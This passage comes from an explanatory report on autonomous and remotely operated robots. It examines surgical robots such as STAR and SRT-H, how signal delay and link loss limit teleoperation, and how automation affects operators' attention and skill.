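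ROBODOC, an early milling robot, hollowed out the thigh bone for hip implants more effectively than human hands, according to *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery*. How accurately a robot cuts bone is a separate matter from how well the operation works for patients, who care more about whether they can walk without pain and whether the implant lasts.

A trial in India is testing a more autonomous version of mBôs in 102 planned procedures, with three months of follow-up. Even if none of the 102 patients had a particular complication, its true rate could be as high as 2.9%, and three months is too short to show whether an implant will loosen after several years. In July 2025 Monogram announced the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw in a patient, as MedTech Dive reported. If a surgeon approved the plan and watched the cutting, the operation was under supervised control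 by the definitions used here. The company plans to launch the autonomous version in late 2027 or early 2028, according to ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet Adds to String of Enabling Technology Deals*.

### Stitching bowel with STAR

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) is designed to handle tissue that moves during surgery. It joins two ends of bowel with a row of stitches. Surgeons in the United States make well over a million joins of this and similar kinds each year. The version of STAR described in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) had one arm with a motorised suturing tool and another with a camera system.

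People first place fluorescent markers, which the camera can detect through blood, on the bowel. STAR waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, measures the bowel's surface and proposes two stitching plans, and the operator picks one. The robot then places a stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, tightens the stitch and measures the bowel again. If the tissue has moved by more than three millimetres, STAR prompts the operator to start a new plan. If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the tool's position and repeats the stitch. This is supervised control in which the robot repeatedly measures *u*, which a bone-milling robot does not need to measure.

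Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel that moved as if a patient were breathing. Each surgeon made one join with hand-held instruments and one with a da Vinci robot.

| | Hand-held | Teleoperated da Vinci | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Average time | 51 minutes | 32 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
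| Average gap between stitches | 2.28 mm | 1.58 mm | 3.05 mm |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 1.04 mm | 0.65 mm | 0.80 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average gap | 45% | 41% | 26% |

STAR needed fewer needle corrections, so it made fewer unnecessary holes in the bowel. Its advantage in consistency is less clear. Saeidi and colleagues measured consistency by dividing the variation in the gaps between stitches by the average gap, which favours STAR because it put its stitches farther apart. In millimetres, the gaps left by surgeons using the da Vinci varied slightly less. STAR aimed for a gap of 3 millimetres, while the surgeons were told to sew as they would in a patient and chose smaller gaps. STAR was better at following a fixed plan than the surgeons, who may not have been trying to follow one.

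STAR then operated on four live pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth by hand. For safety, the operator had to approve each firing of STAR's needle. STAR placed 66% of its 86 stitches correctly on the first attempt, down from 83% on artificial bowel, while the surgeon placed 57% of 21 stitches correctly on the first attempt. STAR averaged 62 minutes, and the surgeon took 26.

After a week of healing, the researchers tested how much pressure each join could hold, stopping at 1.2 pounds per square inch to preserve the tissue. The surgeon's only join and two of STAR's four reached that limit, while STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues concluded that the robot could match expert surgeons. That seems generous when half of its joins held less than a fifth of the pressure that the surgeon's did, although with only five animals the difference could be chance.

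### Software that learns from surgeons

STAR's engineers wrote out the procedure for it. Newer systems learn movements from recordings of people operating. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained one such system on pig gallbladders and tested it on eight new ones, all outside the body. It completed the task on all eight without human correction.

The task was to clip and cut the gallbladder's duct and artery, in 17 steps. SRT-H runs on a da Vinci and combines two AI models. Every three seconds, the first processes recent camera images and generates an instruction in ordinary language, either for the next step or for correcting an error. The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. During training, people deliberately set up errors, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover.

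Recovery matters because errors add up over a long operation, as the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), points out. A robot that completes each step 99% of the time will get through 17 steps only 84% of the time. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* reports that SRT-H corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, so it made many errors but caught them, at least while they were still recoverable. Self-correction works when a clip applier misses the duct and can try again, but not after scissors have cut the wrong duct.

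Eight successes could also come from a fairly unreliable robot, since one that failed in almost a third of operations would still have a 5% chance of completing eight in a row. The conditions were also easier than in a patient. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* notes that there was no breathing or bleeding and that people loaded the clips and changed the tools. SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon but moved more smoothly. In that comparison, the instruments only imitated clipping and cutting so that the robot and surgeon could work on the same tissue.

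In 2026 Yee and colleagues tested learned surgical software in live animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. The trained software then operated on four other rabbits, controlling two robotic arms and the electric current that cuts the tissue. It completed the removal in three, taking 15 to 34 seconds from approaching the appendix to the final cut. In the fourth, a safety limit on an arm's joints stopped the robot before it reached any tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

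The surgeon placed the instruments, could take back control at any moment, and pressed a key to tell the software which stage of the operation it was in. The researchers' program for recognising the stage from video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the software could perform each stage but could not reliably tell which one to perform. Everything else depended on the surgeon's key presses, which a success rate for the robot alone would not show.

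The rabbit operations also provide some evidence that a person isn't always the safer operator. While the software was in control, the instruments stayed within 0.84 millimetres of the pivot point at the incision. Every breach of the 5-millimetre safety limit that day happened while a person was teleoperating the arms. But the people handled different parts of the work from the software, so this wasn't a fair comparison.

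In July 2026 humanoid robots performed two operations on pigs for the first time, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). Humanoid robots aren't necessarily autonomous; the humanoids for bomb disposal, for example, are steered remotely.

Progress has been much slower in patients than in the laboratory. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, by Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, reviewed 129 studies published up to May 2022 and found none that had tested such AI on people. About 90% used simulations or artificial materials, and only four studies used live pigs. AI has improved greatly since then, but finding out how patients fare still requires following them up.

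### Consistency, scarce surgeons and rare complications

One argument for autonomy is that a patient's result shouldn't depend on which surgeon is on duty or how well that surgeon slept. Saeidi and colleagues stress this, and *A systematic review of robotic surgery* (2022) finds some evidence that automation could standardise techniques and reduce complications. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) likewise cites the hope of better precision and fewer errors. Surgeons' skill with robots probably varies a good deal. The *Robotic Cholecystectomy White Paper* (2025) from the American surgeons' society SAGES found that hospitals apply inconsistent standards when deciding who may remove gallbladders with a robot.

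Another argument for autonomy is that many places have too few surgeons. Supervised robots have done little to relieve the shortage so far. STAR needed a supervisor for 62 minutes to do what a surgeon did in 26, so if the supervisor has to be a surgeon, the robot makes the shortage worse. Supervised robots would help more if one surgeon could safely watch several of them or if someone with less training could supervise, but the supervisor would also have to take over when something went wrong. Where the connection is good enough, surgeons elsewhere could operate remotely instead.

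A mediocre robot may be worth having if the alternative is no operation. Suppose a condition kills 10% of untreated patients, 3% of those treated by an autonomous robot and 1% of those treated by a surgeon. The robot would save seven lives per hundred patients in a town without a surgeon, but would lead to two more deaths per hundred in a city hospital if it replaced available surgeons. Regulators who approve the robot for the town would have to stop the city hospital from buying it to save money.

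The main objection to autonomy is that rare complications can outweigh better ordinary results. Suppose automatic stitching reduces leaks from 60 to 40 per 1,000 operations, and one leak in 20 is fatal. It then prevents one death per 1,000 operations. If the robot also misreads the anatomy and causes a fatal injury twice in 1,000 operations, more patients die overall. The robot could still look safer in a trial of 200 robotic operations, because there would be 8 leaks on average instead of 12, and a 67% chance of no such injury.

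The only direct remedy is a large number of operations. In the FDA data, reported injuries and deaths came to about 83 per 100,000 procedures. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous robot's rate was no higher, its developers would need about 3,600 operations with no injuries or deaths. The FDA data miss many cases, so a fair comparison would also require a more careful count of harm in teleoperated surgery.

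Rare disasters happen to human surgeons too, so the objection is a reason to gather better evidence rather than to ban autonomous surgery permanently. It is weakest for bone surgery, where the surgeon can check the plan and the registration before the robot cuts. For soft tissue in patients, teleoperation remains the safer default because surgeons have performed millions of operations, while the software has operated on only a handful of animals. A patient with access to a good surgeon has little to gain from being among the first to undergo autonomous soft-tissue surgery.

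Hospitals could gather some evidence without letting software touch anyone, by running it during teleoperated surgery and comparing the movements it would have made with the surgeon's. This would be a good test of whether the software recognises the stage of an operation, but a poor test of its movements. Yee and colleagues compared different versions of their software in a simulator. As they let more of the vision model adapt to recordings of surgeons, its predictions came closer to the surgeons' movements, but the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strayed dangerously from the incision point rose from 6% to 69%. Once the software is in control, a small error puts the instruments somewhere the surgeon would never have put them, and the recordings contain no example of what to do next.

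## How signal delay and lost connections limit remote control

In most robotic surgery, the surgeon sits a few metres from the patient, so the picture on the console is almost live. Over a long distance, commands and pictures arrive later, and sometimes not at all. A late command still moves the robot, but if the connection is lost, the robot does whatever its designers chose for that situation.

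### Why operators overshoot, then stop and wait

Someone reaching for a cup corrects the movement continuously by eye. Suppose a teleoperator does the same, moving the tool towards its target at a speed proportional to the gap on the screen. With a round-trip delay of *T*, the operator is responding to the gap as it was *T* seconds ago:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k\,e(t-T)$$

Here *e* is the gap, *T* is the delay, and *k* measures how quickly the operator corrects. If *kT* is below about 0.37, the tool settles smoothly on the target. Above that, the operator keeps pushing after the tool has arrived, overshoots and has to come back. Above about 1.57, each swing is larger than the last. An operator who would close 63% of the gap in half a second without delay (*k* = 2 per second) would begin to overshoot at a delay of about 0.18 seconds and lose control at about 0.79 seconds.

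People can avoid this by correcting more gently or steering intermittently. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously moved, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and moved again.

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested this on a more capable arm that copied the operator's hand movements. Black ran video tape between two recorders 26 inches apart to delay the picture by 3.5 seconds. In 360 trials, half of them with the delay, three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg. Nobody told them how to handle the delay, but they all moved, then waited to see the result before moving again. Their first movements were too large in every direction, but this improved with practice. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as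 without it.

Waiting was hard work because the students had to hold the controller still each time, and even breathing could shift it. Black recommended a brake to lock it during waits. When there was no delay, the students judged depth on the flat screen by moving the peg quickly back and forth until the position looked right, but the delay ruled this out.

At shorter delays, people steer without pausing. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, participants followed a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Beyond about 1.5 seconds, they began to pause, which took longer but preserved their accuracy. When they had to keep a set pace, their accuracy fell substantially beyond that delay, and some could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. Moving and waiting therefore protects accuracy only when the job allows extra time, as work on a contaminated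 pipe usually does and surgery on a bleeding artery rarely does.

### Estimating the added time

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had already found that they could sometimes predict how long a delayed task would take from measurements made without any delay. A simple version of the estimate is

$$\text{added time} = N\,(T + t_r)$$

where *N* is the number of pauses and *t*ᵣ is the operator's reaction time. With 30 pauses, a 2-second delay and 0.3 seconds to react, the delay adds 30 × 2.3 = 69 seconds. Saving ten of the pauses would gain 23 seconds, about as much as shortening the delay from 2 seconds to 1.2. Black's results fit this pattern. Completion time rose in a straight line with the number of waits, and each wait added slightly more than the delay itself.

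Precise work needs more pauses. Ferrell found that the number of pauses grew with the logarithm of the distance moved divided by the permitted error. If tightening the tolerance from 4 millimetres to 2 adds two pauses, tightening it from 2 to 1 should add another two. In Black's plate task, a smaller hole significantly slowed the final positioning with the delay but made no clear difference without it. A planner who rehearses a job over a short cable could therefore underestimate how much a tight fit will slow the work over a long link.

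The estimate covers only time. Delay also lowers the catch probability, because a moving tool keeps going until the stop command arrives:

$$\text{distance before braking} = v\,(T + t_r)$$

In the same 2.3 seconds, the saw in the pipe job, moving at 5 millimetres per second, would travel 11.5 millimetres. If the next pipe were only 6 millimetres away, the site would have to slow the saw to less than 2.6 millimetres per second, and further still to allow for braking, or fit a stop that works without the operator.

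### When the force arrives late

Delay is especially awkward with force feedback, because the motors in the controller move the operator's hand directly. Suppose the remote arm presses on a surface that pushes back like a spring of stiffness *K*. The hand feels the force that belonged to its position *T* seconds earlier, which for a short delay is approximately

$$F(t) = -K\,x(t-T) \approx -K\,x(t) + K\,T\,v(t)$$

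Here *x* is how far the hand has pushed in and *v* is its velocity. The first term acts like an ordinary spring. The second pushes the hand in the direction it is already moving, so it adds energy to every swing and can make the arm bounce against the surface. To prevent this, the hand and controller must absorb at least as much energy as the delay adds. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a delay of 0.05 seconds, they need damping of about 25 newton-seconds per metre. If they provide only 10, engineers have to keep the stiffness that the operator feels below 200 newtons per metre, which makes a hard surface feel soft.

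A patented method by Niemeyer and Slotine (1993), in *Telerobotic system*, sends force and velocity in combination instead of separately. In a simple form, the outgoing signal is *u* = *F* + *bv* and the returning one is *w* = *F* − *bv*, where *b* is a constant that the designer chooses. The power that passes through either end of the link is then

$$F\,v = \frac{u^2 - w^2}{4b}$$

Each signal carries its own share of the energy, so a delay only stores that energy until the signal arrives, and the link can't release more than it received. This keeps the arm stable, but the operator still feels contact late, and it can feel soft or sluggish.

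Black suggested showing the force on the screen, where it can't push the operator's hand. The students worked without force feedback and sometimes pressed the gripper so hard against the table that it could only move upwards. They could waste several rounds of moving and waiting before they realized it was stuck.

### How much delay can a surgeon tolerate?

Published limits on delay in remote surgery vary widely. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes an experiment between Baltimore and Singapore that found delays of up to 700 milliseconds acceptable, and another that found a maximum of about 600. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, summarise simulator studies in which performance was maintained below 200 milliseconds and precision dropped substantially above 500 or 700. They argue that the evidence does not yet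 justify the enthusiasm for remote surgery. Some of the disagreement comes from how acceptable performance is defined, since a surgeon may be able to finish a task at a delay that makes it much slower.

Many of the earlier tests also used targets that stayed still. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022), Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues put the target on a platform that moved sideways 12 times a minute, roughly as breathing moves tissue. Thirty-four people, from medical students to senior surgeons, did four tasks with a surgical robot.

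| Task time in seconds | No added delay | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch holes in order, one hand | 18.8 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 27.9 |
| Pass a rope, both hands | 39.6 | 44.9 | 47.5 | 53.8 |
| Move sticks, one hand | 27.2 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 42.3 |
| Transfer rings, both hands | 40.7 | 47.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 |

With a delay of 150 milliseconds, the tasks took 36% to 56% longer than without the delay. The number of faults changed less at first but rose steeply between 200 and 300 milliseconds. When the platform moved with an amplitude of 1 centimetre, its speed reached 12.6 millimetres per second. The target could therefore be 1.3 millimetres from its position on the screen at a delay of 100 milliseconds, and 3.8 millimetres away at 300 milliseconds.

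Nankaku and colleagues set the acceptable limit at 100 milliseconds, partly because task times at 70 and 100 milliseconds did not differ significantly. But even 70 milliseconds slowed people down compared with no delay, so the limit marks a tolerable loss of speed, not a safe level of delay. The five surgeons with robotic experience were not significantly faster at 100 milliseconds than beginners working without delay, though a real difference could easily go undetected in so small a group. Participants always faced the delays in increasing order, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from the longer ones.

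Sites need to be careful when comparing their own delay with such limits, because Nankaku and colleagues counted the time for encoding and decoding the video, while many reports give only the network delay. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* reports that signals took 4 milliseconds to make the round trip between hospitals 150 kilometres apart, but pictures took 92 milliseconds to get from the camera to the screen, so a hospital that quoted only the first figure would seem to have almost no delay.

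### Operating from another city or continent

In the 2001 operation between New York and Strasbourg, the delay was 155 milliseconds. From practice on pigs, the surgeons had concluded that delays above 330 milliseconds were too risky, according to Scientific American's *First Complete Trans-Atlantic Robotic Surgery*. Two surgeons stayed with the patient to stop the robot if necessary, CancerNetwork reported, and she went home after 48 hours. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* recounts that Canadian surgeons later did 21 operations between Hamilton and North Bay, Ontario, without major complications during surgery.

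Remote surgery has since become faster, safer to interrupt and better documented. A surgeon in Shanghai operated on five patients in Kuwait in December 2024 and April 2025, removing three prostates and parts of two kidneys (Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues, *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care*, 2025). *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* describes two lung operations over a much faster link.

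| Remote operations | Patients | Distance | Reported delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Strasbourg, 2001 | 1 | Over 7,000 km | 155 ms | Gallbladder out in 54 minutes, no complications |
| Within Ontario, reported 2003 | 21 | Hamilton to North Bay | 135–140 ms | No major complications during surgery |
| Shanghai to Kuwait, 2024–2025 | 5 | 6,935 km | 167 ms on average | No complications by eight weeks |
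| Chinese randomised trial, 2023–2024 | 32 | 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 ms on average, network only | All completed remotely |
| Lung operations, reported 2026 | 2 | Between two hospitals | At most 12 ms | Both completed remotely |

Better equipment can't remove all of the delay, because light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. The signals between Shanghai and Kuwait travelled 28,000 kilometres round trip, which takes 140 of the 167 milliseconds. Only a more direct route would help much, since a straight cable would cut those 140 milliseconds to about 69.

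The randomised trial is the best evidence so far. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery for prostate cancer or a kidney tumour. Nine withdrew before surgery. All 32 remote operations succeeded by the trial's criteria, which counted any switch to local control as a failure, and so did 30 of the 31 local ones. The other local operation was postponed before the anaesthetic because a cable was crushed. Average blood loss and recovery were similar in the two groups. The remote operations took a median of 151.5 minutes and the local ones 135, but the difference could easily be chance.

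Wang and colleagues decided in advance to accept remote surgery if its success rate was at most 10 percentage points lower than that of local surgery. That is a generous margin for surgery, although a failure could mean only that a local surgeon took over the controls. Thirty-two successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9%. Surgeons reported a much lower workload when operating remotely (29 against 48 on the NASA-TLX), but they knew which kind of surgery they were doing and may have wanted the remote system to work.

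The delays in the Shanghai operations were more than three times the longest average delay in the trial, so the trial does not show that surgery is safe at those delays. The five Kuwaiti patients did well, but even if 45% of such patients had complications, five in a row would avoid them about 5% of the time. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reported complete success without a comparison group, at an average network delay of 38 milliseconds.

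Both the randomised trial and the Kuwait programme kept a surgeon and a second console beside the patient. In Kuwait, the local surgeon was to take control if the delay exceeded 300 milliseconds for more than five minutes, if the pictures or sound failed, if anyone suspected a cyberattack, or if the patient or the robot had a problem. Control passed between the consoles in under five seconds during teaching sessions, when both people were ready. An unexpected handover during heavy bleeding might take longer.

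A 2025 session in London raised the ethical question of keeping a fully trained robotic surgeon as the backup (ERUS, 2025). A hospital with such a surgeon may still want a distant specialist for a rare operation. But these results can't justify remote surgery where patients need it most, in towns that have nobody to take over.

### Remedies and the oversight they give up

| Remedy | How it helps | What the person gives up |
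|---|---|---|
| Motion scaling | Makes each overshoot smaller | Speed, including the speed of pulling away |
| Cable or more direct route | Shortens or steadies the delay | Range and freedom of movement, but no oversight |
| Predictive display | Shows at once where the arm should be | Certainty that the picture is real |
| Shared control | Software at the robot reacts without delay | The power to make every movement |
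| Sending goals | Needs far fewer pauses | The chance to correct or stop each movement in time |

Motion scaling and better connections are the first remedies to try because the operator keeps full control. With five-to-one scaling, however, pulling the tool back 10 centimetres takes half a metre of hand movement, so the controller needs a quick way to change the scale. The choice of link can matter even more. In Canadian tests described in *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications*, a satellite link had a delay of 580 milliseconds, while a wired link had a delay of 64.

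A predictive display draws a simulated arm over the delayed camera picture, and this arm follows the operator's hand immediately. This works well in a room that software can model accurately, but like the virtual model at Fukushima, the display can't show that a cable has moved since the last scan. The display should make the simulated parts look different from the camera picture, and the log should keep both so that an investigator can tell what the operator saw.

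With shared control, software running at the robot's end can hold a safe distance or limit force without waiting for the operator. *Mini-Review of Variable Autonomy for Mobile Manipulation* lists such local autonomy, along with predictive models, among the ways to keep robots responsive. Designers can also put virtual guide rails in the operator's controller, where delay doesn't affect them, but the rails help only if the model positions them correctly.

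In supervised control, the operator sends the robot goals instead of individual movements. If three approved movements can replace 30 small ones, the estimated added time falls from 69 seconds to 6.9. But each movement is longer, and with a 2-second delay, an arm moving at 100 millimetres per second would travel 230 millimetres before the operator could stop it. The operator therefore has to catch errors before approving a movement, and the robot needs its own sensors so that it can stop if something unexpected happens.

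At delays of a second or more, a teleoperator who moves and waits sends each short movement without seeing its effect and can judge it only afterwards. Previewed goals let the person study a movement before the robot makes it, so using them gives up less oversight than it seems to. At delays of a tenth of a second, the person can still correct most movements as they happen, so teleoperation with motion scaling is usually the better choice for an irreversible step.

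### When the signal disappears

A connection with a low average delay can still fail. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in Ukraine in August 2026. Jamming there can drown out the radio signals that operators rely on, and motion scaling doesn't help when commands don't arrive.

Fibre-optic control avoids jamming because the commands travel through a thin cable that the drone trails behind it. Vivdych reports in *20% to 70%* (2026) that such drones make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, though that figure is probably for flying drones. On the ground, a cable can catch on rubble or get crushed under a wheel, and its length limits how far the robot can go. A person stays in control only until the cable breaks, so the robot still needs a rule for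 what to do then.

Another way to deal with lost connections is to use a robot that needs less communication. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian ground robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering. It followed a route that troops had scanned beforehand, which left its crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. A robot with a stored map could in principle keep driving through a jammed area. But the map can't show a mine laid after the scan, and if the crew is watching over the same jammed link, nobody can stop the robot before it reaches the mine.

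Links can also fail partially. When the cameras at Fukushima stopped sending pictures, the connection to the control room was still working. Losing commands while the video continues may be more dangerous, because an operator who can still see the robot may not realise that the stop button no longer reaches it. A line can also have too little bandwidth even when its delay is low. *Impact of the suboptimal communication network environment on telerobotic surgery performance* reported an average network delay of 4 milliseconds even on a line of 3 megabits per second, although the robot's signals averaged 5.2 megabits per second, so a monitor that measured only delay would have missed the shortage.

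Backup connections protect against some delays and outages. The hospital in Kuwait had a 5G connection as a backup to its fibre line, and the system switched to it during the first operation when the delay briefly exceeded 300 milliseconds. However, both ends communicated through one relay server in Shanghai, so the 5G connection would not have helped if that server had failed.

The right behaviour for a robot that has lost its operator depends on what it is doing:

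| When the link fails | Reasonable default | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Driving towards a suspicious bag | Stop, then return along the recorded path after a set time | Someone may have stepped into the path |
| Touching a bomb | Hold still | The arm may sag or run out of power |
| Cutting a pipe | Stop the blade and leave it in place | The blade may jam |
| Holding tissue in a patient | Hold still while the local surgeon takes control | Breathing may pull the tissue against the grip |
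| Carrying supplies under fire | Continue to the nearest cover on a stored map | Nobody can stop it |

A stopped robot is an easy target in a war zone, so there is more reason to let a robot keep going after it loses its connection, but only if it can do little harm on the way. A robot that carries a weapon or handles a bomb shouldn't start a new irreversible step until the connection is restored.

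Designers also have to decide how long the signal can be interrupted before the robot treats the link as lost. A robot driving at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres before it begins to brake if it waits half a second, and 15 centimetres if it waits a tenth. But the shorter limit will also make it stop for many harmless gaps in the signal. Slowing down as soon as the signal becomes patchy is a sensible compromise. When the link returns, the robot should discard commands that are more than a fraction of a second old and wait for the operator to engage the controller again, because the operator's hand has probably moved.

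### A test to run before relying on the link

A site can check most of this in a few days with the real robot, the real connection and a harmless copy of the job:

1. Measure the whole round trip. Film the operator's hand and the screen together with a high-speed camera, and count the frames between a hand movement and its appearance on the screen. At 240 frames per second, each frame is about 4 milliseconds. Repeat this at busy times of day and keep the worst values as well as the average, because the first Kuwait operation averaged 181 milliseconds but peaked at 304.
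2. Have the people who will do the work complete the practice job with no added delay, with the normal delay and with the worst measured delay. Mix the order so that practice doesn't favour one condition. Count errors and pauses as well as time.
3. Show the operator an unexpected hazard while the tool is moving, and measure how far the tool travels before it stops. Compare the longest distance with the smallest gap in the real job.
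4. Cut the link without warning at the worst moments, such as in mid-cut or with a load in the gripper. Cut the commands and the pictures separately as well as together, then restore them and check that the robot doesn't jump.
5. If someone on site is supposed to take control, time how long that takes when the person isn't expecting it.

The site should set the pass criteria before testing starts. To show with 95% confidence that the robot mishandles fewer than 5% of lost connections, the site would need to cut the connection 59 times in a row without a failure, which is feasible because software can make the cuts automatically. If the robot passes the delay tests but fails when the connection is lost, the site would have to change what the robot does on its own or keep someone close enough to take over, because a faster connection will not fix the problem.

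## Keeping the operator attentive, ready to take over and skilled

A person who is close enough to take over from a robot may still fail to do so because they weren't watching, need time to work out what is going on, or haven't steered by hand for a year. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation itself causes much of this problem. The paper is mainly about process plants, but the argument applies to any machine that a person may have to take over.

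Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. This leaves the operator mostly supervising, but also handling abnormal situations that nobody could specify in advance. These situations require more skill than usual, yet the operator has had less practice than someone who does the whole job by hand.

Experienced plant operators move a process to a new setting with a few smooth corrections, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing around the target. Without practice, people lose, in particular, their sense of when and how strongly to correct, so an expert who has spent a year watching a screen may steer like a beginner. The delay in a remote link makes this worse. In the delay model for teleoperation, overshoot begins when the correction rate multiplied by the delay exceeds about 0.37. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a practised operator who corrects at a rate of 1.5 per second stays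 below the limit, at 0.3. An operator who is out of practice and corrects at 2.5 per second exceeds it, at 0.5, and may be unable to tell whether a fault in the robot or their own steering is causing the swings.

Operators also need to know how the machine behaves, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on experience they had gained by running the plants by hand, which their successors would not have.

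Lack of practice can offset part of the benefit of better software. Suppose a robot needs rescuing three times a year and its operator fails at one rescue in ten, which makes 0.3 failed rescues a year. Better software cuts the need for rescues to 0.3 a year, but the operator, now out of practice, fails at half of them. That leaves 0.15 failed rescues a year, so a tenfold cut in the need for rescues has only halved the failures. A site can recover the rest of the benefit by keeping its operator in practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

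### Watching a screen where nothing happens

According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. The supervised saw cut could be the best choice if the person and the automatic stop together caught 70% of the errors, but never if they caught only 40%. If they catch 70% in the first half hour of a four-hour shift and 30% after that, the average is 35%, which is too low. Someone who tested the arrangement for only twenty minutes would measure 70% and approve it.

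Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms to detect faults, with further alarms in case the first ones fail. Software can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a joint in a robot's arm gradually stiffens, the controller pushes harder and the arm stays on its path until the motor reaches its limit. The motor current would reveal the problem much earlier, and TEPCO monitors it in the Fukushima arm.

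Even a fully attentive supervisor may be unable to check the software. If a program weighs more information than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that where a person must check the details, the computer has to make decisions at a speed and by methods that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. This inefficiency matters little for a robot that can stand still while it waits.

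Leaving a real decision to the person may also keep them alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled the weapon release than under full automation. Research on cars is less consistent. Drivers looked away from the road much more under partial automation in some studies but not in others, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025).

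### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that people with more automation do better while it works and worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 analysis that pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. In one experiment, people used an expert system for a navigation task. Those who had relied on it more were slower to decide after it failed, and had been less aware of the situation.

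The analysis used a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one scored higher, and *D* the number in which it scored lower. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
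|---|---|
| Performance while the software worked | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

In six of the experiments, which compared software that only analysed information with software that also chose or carried out actions, the degree of automation had a rank correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. This seems a strong reason to keep people involved in decisions they may have to take over, but only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and a rank correlation shows the direction of an effect, not its size. Most of the 18 experiments used students. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) also suggests that the danger lies more in automating actions than in automating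 decisions. Its 30 participants recovered worse from failures when software had been carrying out the actions for them, but automating the decisions didn't lower their awareness.

The pooled experiment closest to hazardous robotic work is *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm. It showed both the greatest benefit to routine performance and the greatest loss of awareness.

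Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that any of this applies to experts doing complicated jobs. They used data from a full nuclear control room simulator, where professional crews ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. When a valve failed to close, crews with more support coped no worse, and their awareness scores were higher.

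Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed while the support software kept working, so the experiment hadn't tested a failure of the automation. The awareness score measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but they also needed to know what those readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

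Both sides could be right about different failures. Good software that is working properly may well help the supervisor respond when a drum slips, as it did with the valve. But if the software labels a live pipe as empty, its help is wrong, and the control room experiment is no evidence that experts would cope. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that complex systems are too unpredictable for anyone to deduce performance from general experimental results. That is a good reason for a site to test its own crew on its own robot, with both kinds of failure. Wickens and colleagues agree that the question remains open for real workplaces.

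### Taking over in time

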